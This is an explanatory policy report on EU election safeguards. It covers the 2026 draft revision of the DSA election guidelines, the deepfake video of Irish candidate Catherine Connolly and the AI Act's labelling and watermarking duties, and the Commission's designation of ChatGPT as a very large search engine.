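In the toolkit, a stress test is a tabletop exercise that can last from two hours to a whole day. Authorities, platforms and civil society groups work through a scenario based on a past incident or an expected threat, such as a deepfake of a candidate, and check whether they know whom to contact. If an election is called at short notice, the Board advises coordinators to concentrate on contacts and emergency channels.

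Coordinators have no power to enforce the duties on election risks, so they can do little if a platform ignores them. The Board describes their role as raising awareness, sharing information and bringing people together. The toolkit is hard to evaluate because the Board restricted the examples and case studies behind it to internal use.

The German election of February 2025 was an early test of this arrangement. According to Democracy Reporting International, the Commission oversaw it only indirectly, through non-binding guidance, the Code, the Rapid Response System and cases that were already open.

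### Who pressed for a revision

The Commission had reserved the right to revise the guidelines as technology and experience changed, and the political push to do so came in 2026. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had written to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In the letter, which became public on 19 March, he asked for an urgent update with stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states. France is due to elect Macron's successor in 2027.

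The European Council, made up of the member states' heads of state or government, then called for a swift revision. The European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* gave the rapid development of generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation as reasons, and also cited two years of experience with the DSA and the disinformation code.

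The European Commission opened the draft revision for comment for two weeks, from 10 to 23 November 2026, half the time it had allowed in 2024. On 19 November the European Board for Digital Services (2026) expected adoption before the end of the year. The revision was still a draft in early December, so the 2024 guidelines remained current.

### What the draft would change

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes.

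**Foreign interference.** Under the draft, platforms should detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour early and dismantle the networks behind it. The 2024 text already recommends rules against fake accounts, bot networks and coordinated deception, so the draft mainly adds an emphasis on speed and on whole networks. This approach also works when AI writes the posts, because the platform need not judge whether they are true. It depends on telling a hidden network from a group of enthusiastic supporters, and on the definition of "foreign interference", which was itself disputed in Hungary.

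**Recommender systems.** Platforms should look into suspicious trends before they reach a mass audience and check their algorithms for manipulation ahead of each national election. They should also record every change to their recommender systems during the six months before a vote. This record could help investigators more than any of the other proposals. After the Romanian election of 2024, the Commission had to order TikTok to preserve evidence. With such a record, the Commission could check whether a candidate's sudden rise followed a change to the algorithm. Because any of the 27 member states can call an election at a few weeks' notice, a platform can be sure of having a six-month record only if it keeps one all the time.

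**AI-generated content.** The 2026 draft recommends that platforms label deepfakes clearly, keep the labels on when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates. The advice on labels mostly repeats the 2024 guidelines, which already recommend that labels survive sharing on the same platform. The harder case remains, in which someone downloads a deepfake and posts it on another platform, where the label disappears unless that platform detects the fake itself.

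The advice on removal is new, but it covers only illegal deepfakes. Whether a deepfake is illegal depends on national law, so a platform's moderators may have to judge overnight whether a clip counts as defamation in Slovakia. A misleading but lawful deepfake would get a label and could stay online.

Platforms should give candidates dedicated contact channels and deal swiftly with threats, harassment and impersonation, treating every candidate the same way. Equal treatment is important because a campaign could also use such a channel to report a rival's satire. The 2024 text also recommends that platforms show that their moderation decisions do not affect the equality of candidates.

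Within 30 days after an election, each platform should send the Commission and national authorities a report on how it reduced the risks, and publish a version of it. This would be a big improvement on the yearly assessments, which can appear many months after a vote. But the deadline falls just as the recommended minimum period for special measures ends, so a report may miss late problems, such as a dispute over the result.

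Macron got part of what he asked for. The tests and the record would increase scrutiny of algorithms, and national authorities would receive the reports. But guidelines cannot give member states a share of the Commission's power to enforce the rules on systemic risks.

On AI, the two versions compare as follows.

| Subject | 2024 guidelines | 2026 draft, in the Commission's summary |
|---|---|---|
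| Labels on deepfakes | "Clearly label, or otherwise make distinguishable through prominent markings" | "clearly labelled" |
| Labels after sharing | Content "retains its label once it is shared by other users on the platform" | "keep their label when shared" |
| Deepfakes of candidates | Rules against "impersonation of candidates" and "deceptive manipulated media"; no specific call for fast removal | Illegal ones "should come down fast" |
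| AI content in recommender systems | Consider measures to "limit the amplification" of deceptive AI content | Tests for manipulation before every national election, whatever the content |
| False answers from AI systems | Reliable sources, warnings, accuracy targets | Not among the five main changes |

### Obligation and neutrality

The strongest argument that the guidelines hide obligations is the burden of proof in the 2024 press release. CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, noted that burden in *Uncertainties and Good Intentions* (2024) but criticised the guidelines on other grounds. It complained that the Commission had not defined terms such as "disinformation" or "integrity of the electoral process". It thought that cutting off advertising income from posts that fact-checkers had called false could amount to indirect state censorship. It also warned that governments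 could pressure platforms under the guise of informing them about risks.

CELE welcomed the references to freedom of expression and the advice on official information and media literacy. Its deeper objection was to the DSA itself, which makes companies do more as a risk grows, whereas human rights law requires a state that limits speech to use the least restrictive means. CELE argued that political speech needs more protection during a campaign, and wanted platforms to be more certain than usual before moderating posts about candidates.

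The draft strengthens the charge of hidden obligations in one respect. Companies have wide discretion in following advice to assess recommender systems "regularly", but almost none in meeting a 30-day deadline or keeping a six-month record, because anyone can see whether they complied and it is hard to think of an equally effective substitute for a missing record. If the Commission still expects companies that depart from the guidelines to prove that their measures are as good, these two recommendations would work much like rules.

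Yet these recommendations threaten free expression least, because they require a company to document its own conduct and do not touch anything a user has posted. They are also precise, which meets CELE's complaint about vague terms. The advice on "suspicious trends" and on removing illegal deepfakes "fast" is more concerning. A grassroots campaign can look suspicious when it suddenly takes off, and a moderator short of time and unsure about national law may well remove a parody to be safe.

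The European Commission describes the draft as content-neutral, saying that the guidelines do not suggest or request the deletion of lawful content or single out any viewpoint. This addresses the charge of censorship but not the charge about obligations, since a neutral rule can still be binding. The description is mostly fair to the five changes, because fake networks, algorithm tests and reports all concern how a service works, regardless of which side a post favours.

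The label "content-neutral" fits the 2024 guidelines less well. They do not ask platforms to delete lawful posts either, but they do advise reducing the reach of false ones, which requires judging what a post says. If the final version keeps this advice, "content-neutral" will accurately describe how the guidelines treat deletion and political viewpoint, but not how they treat the reach of lawful posts.

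The EU could settle the argument over obligations by writing the deadline and the record into the DSA, which would require votes by Parliament and the member states. A special committee of Parliament took a step in that direction in June 2026, when it asked for binding tools and stronger sanctions as part of the European Democracy Shield, the EU's programme against interference in its democracies, according to the European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). But the DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption, and an amendment that took as long would come too late for the French presidential election.

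## A faked video of an Irish candidate, and the AI Act's labelling duties

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Late on the Tuesday before the vote, after the last television debate, a video appeared on Facebook that looked like a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate leading in the polls, had withdrawn, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it. A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent, Paul Cunningham, then told viewers that Friday's vote would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

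There is little room to dispute that the video was false, showed real people, and misled voters about whether there would be an election. The case is therefore a good test of what the AI Act's rules on synthetic media, which took effect the following summer, would and would not have changed.

### How the video spread and came down

Estimates of the audience differ widely. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed it. The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media* cited a reported 160,000 views, and the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* mentioned tens of thousands on X as well. Ireland has about 3.6 million registered voters, so even 160,000 views would equal less than 5% of that number,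 and some people will have watched more than once. None of the counts includes copies shared in private chats.

Staff at Ireland's Electoral Commission spotted the video at 10.30 p.m. and alerted Meta before midnight, through a channel agreed with the platforms beforehand. Art O'Leary, the commission's head, told a parliamentary committee a month later that Meta had suspended the account by the time people got out of bed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. The Irish Times reported that the video was up for almost 12 hours and that Meta acted after a newspaper contacted it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a video that appeared late on Tuesday and stayed up that long would still have been online well into Wednesday morning.

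O'Leary thought the system had worked. He also pointed out that the Electoral Commission has no regulatory authority and cannot investigate, so the result depended on Meta's willingness to act.

Meta said it removed the account because it does not allow content that impersonates people, brands or organisations. That rule applies whether or not AI is used, so it would also have covered a fake bulletin with human actors.

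Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, asked Meta what the company had done and reminded it of its election duties under the DSA, but did not ask it to take the video down. The regulator's chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that the regulator's role was to understand whether platforms had acted appropriately. It would send its evaluation to the European Commission, which enforces those duties, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*.

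The platforms labelled the video differently. X left it up with a "manipulated media" label, according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*. YouTube's copy carried a notice that it was synthetic, while Facebook's had none. YouTube then closed the channel for impersonation, but RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported that some of the channel's videos had already been online for more than a month. In one of them, a fake presenter announced that 56% of the ballots were spoilt.

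Less prominent fakes got less attention. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) reports that platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated items that EDMO Ireland, a group of researchers and fact-checkers co-funded by the EU, flagged through the Rapid Response System. YouTube acted on eight and TikTok on five, while Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn did nothing about the seven they received. Meta said that it did not allow AI impersonations of real people, yet four of the items it left alone showed real people. Its overnight response to the Connolly video was therefore probably due more to the election authority's alert and the press coverage than to its usual practice.

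O'Leary did not know where the video had come from, and the maker's motive is unknown. Aidan O'Brien of EDMO Ireland noticed that it mixed genuine footage with AI-generated scenes, and that RTÉ's set and graphics and the pronunciation of names were correct. He took this as a sign that the maker knew Irish politics and media well and was probably not working from abroad, according to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*.

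Some viewers believed the news even though the account was called "RTÉ News AI" and its page carried the description "NOT The Real RTE News!". The Journal also found the word "Veo", the name of Google's video generator, in tiny, half-transparent letters in the corner of the account's videos.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the rules on marking and labelling. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

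Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered so that it resembles a real person, place, object, event or other entity, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", in the European Commission's wording. The Connolly video meets this definition even though some of its footage was genuine, because AI produced the announcement itself.

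Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the maker's intentions do not affect whether something counts as a deepfake, according to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A convincing fake made as a joke would therefore still count.

Other material from the Irish campaign is harder to classify. The Journal found many videos in which computer-generated women told viewers that democracy had eroded and that they should spoil their votes. Because these women do not exist, the videos probably fall outside the definition, however real the speakers look. The Journal also described an AI image of a large march behind a #spoilthevote banner, on a street that looked like O'Connell Street in Dublin but matched no real place. It is debatable whether this image resembles an existing place or event. Videos of invented supporters can still mislead voters about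 how popular a cause is.

The Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The publisher must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, which could mean a line in the credits instead of a notice across the picture. According to a summary of the draft guidelines on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the word "evidently" excludes any work whose nature is ambiguous.

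The owner of "RTÉ News AI" could have cited the page's description to claim satire. The argument is weak, because the video contained no recognisable joke. Liz Carolan, who writes a newsletter on democracy and technology, also told RTÉ that a quick look at the page showed it was not satire. A comedy programme that used the same fake bulletin in a sketch would be a harder case. The programme would probably count as satire, but a clip from it posted without context might look just like the Irish video.

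Under a separate rule for text, anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated or AI-altered writing to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the account had published its false story as an article, this rule would have applied instead of the one on deepfakes. The exception suits newspapers, which can use AI for a first draft and have an editor check it. A partisan website can also use it easily, because its owner can read an article, approve it and accept responsibility for it. The exception applies whether or not the article is true.

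### What the maker of the AI tool must do

Article 50(2) requires providers, such as Google for Veo, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

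The duty covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. It can also cover a company whose system is not on the EU market if people use the system's output in the EU. The Commission would not apply it where that use was incidental or unforeseeable. A company that modifies someone else's generator and offers it under its own name also becomes a provider.

This duty might have made very little difference to the Irish video. Google already puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in its own generators' output, and the account's videos carried Veo's visible mark. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the Irish government's AI advisory council, told RTÉ that mainstream AI models usually refuse to make deepfakes of known people without their consent, but that other systems allow it. The maker may therefore have combined several tools, some with marks and some without.

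### What a campaign or company that publishes the video must do

If a rival party had made and posted the video, the party would be a deployer, so Article 50(4) would require it to disclose that AI had generated or manipulated the content.

Article 50(5) adds that the notice must be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility requirements, and reach people by the time they first see the video. The Irish page would almost certainly fail this test even though it called itself fake, because someone who comes across the clip in a feed or a group chat doesn't see the description on the profile page. Scannell said the video looked so real that he checked other news sites first, and he saw that it was AI only when he went back to the Facebook page.

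Campaigns often hire others to make their material. To identify the deployer in such arrangements, the Commission looks at who decides how to use AI. A company that orders an advertisement and leaves it to the agency whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, if a party left those decisions to its agency, the agency would have to label a commissioned video, although voters would associate the video with the party. A party that told its agency to make a deepfake of an opponent would be much closer to being a deployer itself.

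Staff who follow the organisation's instructions do not count as separate deployers. If volunteers make a deepfake on the party's behalf, the party has the duty to label it. This does not apply to a supporter who makes one on their own initiative.

Foreign organisations have the same duty if they foresee that people in the EU will see the deepfake, and the Commission considers posting it on the globally accessible internet enough to meet that condition. The duty therefore covers a foreign state broadcaster that publishes a fake about an Irish candidate, but a national authority has little leverage over an organisation with no staff or money in the EU.

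A labelled deepfake can still be unlawful. A party that labelled the Connolly video properly would comply with Article 50 but could face a claim under national law, for example for defamation.

### Why an anonymous private user has no duty

The exemption for purely personal, non-professional use extends to public posts. The European Commission's examples include individuals who, in their personal capacity, generate deepfakes that circulate on social media. If the owner of "RTÉ News AI" was a private person who acted for fun or out of political conviction, Article 50(4) would not have required a label.

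The Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings a person an economic benefit. The TikTok accounts that posted AI videos of invented protests to qualify for the platform's payments would therefore probably have to label the videos. O'Brien and Culloty found that YouTube paid the creators of nine of the false election videos they reported, but they did not say whether "RTÉ News AI" earned anything.

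Without the exemption, a national authority could fine someone for sending friends an unlabelled joke video, and the state would be regulating private expression on a huge scale. But the exemption gives the same protection to someone who fakes a news bulletin days before a vote. The Commission could have excluded public posts, since a post that anyone can see is hardly private, but its social media example suggests that such posts can be exempt.

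Even if the account's owner had a duty to label the video, an authority would have to find out who the owner was before enforcing that duty. A month after the vote, nobody in Ireland had publicly identified the owner.

### What the platform must do

Facebook, YouTube and X did not make the video, and the Commission says that platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help users detect AI content, but they do not breach the AI Act if they refuse.

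The DSA is therefore the main route to the platforms, and its closest provision to the AI Act is Article 35(1)(k), which covers prominent markings on deepfakes. The two laws overlap less than they seem to, because the AI Act's duty applies to every professionally published deepfake, while the DSA requires platforms to take reasonable measures to reduce systemic risks. A single unlabelled deepfake in Ireland would breach the AI Act if a campaign had published it, but would rarely be enough on its own to establish a breach of the DSA.

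In *Guidelines for candidates on keeping safe online during elections*, published in April 2026, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán told candidates that a deepfake online "should be clearly labelled", and explained that the DSA guidelines recommend this to certain very large services. A candidate might easily take that for a rule that applies to every deepfake on every site, but no such rule exists.

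### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) sets out what providers' marking must achieve but not how to do it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the detail. Six independent experts drafted it over nine months with contributions from companies, researchers, civil society groups and member states, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Its two sections cover marking and detection by providers and labelling by deployers. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

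The Code covers marks in images, audio, video and text, and it combines techniques because each fails in its own way. There are two main ones:

- Metadata is information attached to a file, such as which tool made it and when. A company can sign it cryptographically, so that anyone can tell whether someone has altered it. It can hold a lot of detail, but it disappears if a person takes a screenshot or a website strips it out.
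- A watermark is a pattern within the content itself, too faint for people to notice. It can survive a screenshot or compression better than metadata can, but it carries much less information and heavy editing can destroy it.

Watermarks and signed metadata cover some of each other's weaknesses when used together. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Google's SynthID watermark and C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, as the basis of the company's approach.

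Text is the hardest content to watermark because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. A text watermark slightly changes which words the model chooses, and software can later detect the pattern statistically if the text is long enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most social media comments are shorter than that, so a network of fake accounts that uses AI to write short posts about a candidate would leave no watermark in them.

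The Act also requires AI output to be detectable, because a mark is useful only if someone can read it. EDMO Ireland used the detector in Google's Gemini app, along with another tool, to check suspicious items during the Irish campaign. Anthropic, one of the signatories, expects other developers to introduce their own text watermarks. Unless companies share their detectors, a fact-checker with a doubtful text would have to try several, and a negative result from one would not rule out another developer's watermark.

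The Code advises deployers on how to design and place labels, with separate advice for satire and for text that an editor has checked. An annex provides a common EU icon in three variants. The icon is optional, so voters may still see different notices on different sites.

The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. This mainly affects enforcement, because a signatory can show that it complies with Article 50 by following the Code, and the authorities will concentrate on checking whether it does. A company that does not sign must comply with the same law and prove by other means that its methods are good enough.

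By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, with 103 signed up to the section for providers and 219 to the section for deployers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Several makers of well-known generators had not signed, including xAI (which makes Grok), Midjourney, ByteDance, Amazon and the voice specialist ElevenLabs. Companies can mark their output without signing, and Google counts ElevenLabs among its partners in marking AI output. The deployers included advertising agencies, news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, but no political parties.

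### Dates, fines and enforcers

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of systems new to the market | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of systems already on the market before August | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for systems intended to influence votes | Mostly providers | December 2027 |

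Most of the popular generators were on the market before August, so the marking duty has covered them only since the beginning of this month. The 2026 elections in Hungary and Spain therefore do not show how well the duty works.

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, as PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) noted, or €15 million if that is more. The percentage is half the DSA's maximum. National market surveillance authorities, which also check whether products on sale meet EU rules, enforce the article. The Commission's AI Office can supervise a system directly if the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, which is probably true of many of the best-known generators.

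Three authorities might each have a role in a case like the Irish one, though none of them could order Facebook to delete the video within the hour. The Commission would look at Facebook under the DSA, a market surveillance authority would look at whoever published the video, and the AI Office might look at the generator.

A chatbot that a campaign uses to persuade individual voters would be a typical high-risk system intended to influence votes, but software that only helps with a campaign's logistics would not count. Providers of high-risk systems must, for example, manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due in August 2026. Uuk gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, and the earlier one applies to uses on the Act's list, such as influencing votes. The 2027 French presidential election will take place before these duties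 apply.

The delay would have made no difference to the Connolly video. Google offers Veo for making videos in general, so Veo is not "intended" to influence votes, even if one of its users wants to use it for that.

### Where marking fails

The obvious objection to Article 50 is that people who want to deceive voters will not label their work. A campaign that posts a fake bulletin two days before a vote has accepted a far greater risk than a fine for a missing label. The labelling duty does not cover private individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It mostly affects organisations that need to protect their reputation, which are also the least likely to publish such a video.

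Marking has less of this weakness because the tool does it automatically, without the user's cooperation. But users can choose their tool. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model itself, and run it at home. If watermarking is a separate step in the software, a user with some skill can remove it.

The Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50. But the European Commission distinguishes complete systems from their components, so a developer that publishes only a model, which others must build into a system, has no marking duty. The Commission only encourages such developers to build marking in. Some may do so, and Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its open-weight image models, has signed both sections of the Code. Older models without built-in marking will stay in circulation regardless of who signs.

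Labels can also be lost when a video is copied. The Connolly video was on at least three platforms. YouTube's label is not part of the video, as O'Brien and Culloty point out, so anyone who saved the YouTube copy would have had a version without the label. A watermark is harder to lose, though filming a screen with a phone may defeat it.

If labelling succeeds and most AI content carries a mark, people may begin to trust whatever has none, including the most carefully made fakes. A mark also shows only where content came from, not whether it is accurate. A misleading video cut together from real footage will have no mark, even though a party's video of an accurate chart will have one if AI animated it.

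### What marking can still do

Supporters of marking can accept all of this and still think it worthwhile, partly because genuine content can be marked too. RTÉ could sign its real bulletins with metadata that identifies the broadcaster, and a journalist or platform could then check whether a supposed bulletin came from RTÉ. This works without the forger's cooperation, but only if people or software check, and few voters will inspect a file's metadata.

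The other part is more promising because it does not depend on voters. A platform can scan uploads for known watermarks and label what it finds, or send it to a moderator if it shows a candidate in the week before a vote. O'Brien and Culloty found no evidence that platforms in Ireland scanned or labelled content before somebody reported it, even though most of the AI content they flagged was of poor quality and often had telltale flaws. Google had the best opportunity because it owns both Veo and YouTube, where the fake RTÉ channel seems to have been active since early September.

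The AI Act does not require platforms to look for marks in AI-generated content. If the Commission wants routine scanning, it will have to use the DSA. The 2024 election guidelines already recommend scanning, but they are not binding.

Marking would achieve almost nothing if most fakes came from intelligence services with their own software, but the Irish campaign suggests a more mixed picture. The Journal attributed the quality of the videos more to how easy the tools had become to use than to any plan to tamper with the election, and noted that fakes could fool people even when their creators did not intend it.

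The image of the march is the best example. The person who posted it on X on 3 October said in replies that it was AI-generated. The next day a Facebook page with 59,000 followers, Lawyers for Justice Ireland, used the same picture to rebut reports that few people had come to a protest. The replies on X did not accompany the picture to Facebook. A watermark in the picture could have, and Facebook could have added a label as soon as the page posted it.

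## Chatbots that answer voters, from Bing to ChatGPT

The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly reached voters because somebody posted it, but a chatbot can mislead a voter without any post. If someone asks which day to vote and the chatbot gives the wrong date, nobody else sees the answer, including moderators and fact-checkers.

The Commission first raised this risk with companies on 14 March 2024, when it sent requests for information to eight very large services: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Bing and Google Search, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024). The Commission asked how they dealt with "hallucinations" (false information that an AI system invents), viral deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The questions covered AI content that people spread on the services as well as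 content that the services' own tools create. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, which ranged from the protection of minors to intellectual property.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the Commission relies on companies to disclose what it cannot find out by other means. Microsoft's reply about Bing left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted, so on 17 May the Commission followed up with a legally binding request. The request covered the chatbot "Copilot in Bing" and the image generator "Image Creator by Designer", according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Microsoft had until 27 May to reply, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament election. If it missed the deadline,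 it risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover and daily penalties.

No formal proceedings against Bing appear to have followed. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists fines or preliminary findings against X, Temu, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, but none against Microsoft. Microsoft may have satisfied the Commission, or the matter may have become less urgent after the election.

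The Commission could question Microsoft about Copilot because the chatbot was part of Bing, which was already designated as a very large search engine. ChatGPT was not part of any designated service, so the Commission had to decide what kind of service it was.

### Search engine, platform or both

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store other people's information. It lists three kinds: services that only transmit data, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosts, which store what users give them. An online platform is a host that also spreads its users' material to the public. The DSA defines search engines separately without clearly assigning them to one of the three kinds, and legal scholars disagree about where they belong. Chatbots are even harder to classify because they generate their own answers.

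Some scholars concluded that chatbots cannot be hosts. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes the argument Philipp Hacker and two colleagues made in 2023, that the user asks for information but does not provide it, and the model produces the text. Hacker and his colleagues also relied on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's top court held that a host can lose that status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company that generates the text interferes far more than one that promotes it.

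The argument that ChatGPT is a search engine starts from Article 3(j) DSA, which defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT can search the web and summarise what it finds, with links, and nothing in Article 3(j) requires a list of links. The AI Act's preamble also describes chatbots that search the web as one way to provide a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Commission put substance over form in deciding who counted as the "provider" of X when it issued its 2025 fine.

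ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, using what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this is still a form of search, because the training data include much of the internet and the user gets the same kind of answer. This stretches the meaning of search, since a model that answers from its training does not search any websites. The difference matters in practice for elections, because a model has no information about the date of a snap election called after its training ended unless it looks the date up.

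The case for treating ChatGPT as a platform depends on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Their makers can list them publicly for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse think this meets the definition of a platform, whereas ordinary prompts do not, because ChatGPT does not publish them. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether custom GPTs reach 45 million people in the EU. They therefore called ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform, and wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of both parts.

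There was also an argument against the platform label, which would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content, as *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out. Platform law generally protects a company from liability for what its users upload. The label would probably have protected OpenAI less than this suggests, because the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provides, and ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's model.

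### The designation of 31 August 2026

OpenAI has to publish how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search feature, and that number rose quickly after the feature came out in October 2024. The two earliest figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
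|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had 120.4 million users, far above the threshold. The Commission then aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but took until 31 August. In the meantime, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had to judge language models "case-by-case", according to The News International's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*.

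The European Commission's published reasoning is very short. The Commission said that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission used "hybrid" to mean a mixture of chat and search, which is not how Lorente and Gardhouse use the word. It did not call ChatGPT a platform or mention custom GPTs.

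ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot classed as a very large search engine. It is the third service in that category, after Google Search, with 364 million monthly users, and Bing, with 119 million.

### Which answers the designation covers

The designation clearly covers answers for which ChatGPT searches the web, but whether it covers the rest of the conversation is uncertain. Politico reported that, according to Stan, a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

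Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), consultants who have argued since 2023 for bringing ChatGPT under the DSA, read the law more broadly in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Article 34 makes a company assess its service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. Even if it is not, they argue, the company has to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, which depends on the design of the underlying model. The European Commission also said that the designation would let it investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

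Earlier designations suggest a narrower reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. But those decisions separated private messages from public posts, and ChatGPT has no similar division. It gives answers with and without web search in the same window, and the system often decides whether to search.

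Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT when the polls open. The system searches the web, and the DSA's strictest duties apply to the answer. She then asks which party would do most for renters, and the model replies from its training data. This second answer may influence her vote more, but the designation may not cover it. If OpenAI changed how often ChatGPT searches, it would also change how much of the service was clearly covered.

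OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT's search. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because people do not control when it searches the web. They cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. The choice of whom to count no longer affects whether ChatGPT meets the threshold, but it shows how much of ChatGPT's use may lie outside the designation.

### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

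OpenAI must meet the same duties as Google and Bing, including the yearly risk assessment and audit, from January 2027 (or the end of December, according to PPC Land). It also needs a compliance team separate from its other operations. Its advertising archive must cover the ads that ChatGPT began showing in Europe in August 2026.

Data access will be less useful to many researchers on ChatGPT than on a social network, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Approved researchers can demand internal data, but others have a right only to what is publicly accessible on the service.

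The Commission supervises OpenAI on these duties together with Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, since the company's EU base is in Dublin.

OpenAI's first assessment is due before the French presidential election of spring 2027. French voters will probably not be able to read it before they vote, because companies publish their assessments so late.

The 2024 election guidelines, including their advice for services that create AI content, also apply to ChatGPT once it has these duties. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote that AI companies have little guidance on how to assess their risks, which is true in general but less so for elections.

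### Chatbots that remain outside

There are now three very large search engines, and they include no other standalone chatbot, such as Anthropic's Claude, the French company Mistral's assistant, or Perplexity, which combines a chatbot with web search.

A chatbot can fall outside the Digital Services Act's rules for very large online platforms and search engines for several reasons. It may have fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It may not search the web, which makes it doubtful that it counts as a search engine. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no online service to designate.

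The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrates them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe. Such integration allowed the Commission to question Microsoft about Copilot in Bing, and it is the basis for the Commission's case over Grok in X. The same model can therefore be subject to the DSA's strictest duties in one product but not in another.

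Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) advises companies whose products have search or recommendation features and many EU users to expect designation eventually. That advice is too strong for most of them, since the threshold of 45 million monthly users is high. But search is now a standard feature of AI assistants, so the number of users will usually decide whether an assistant is designated.

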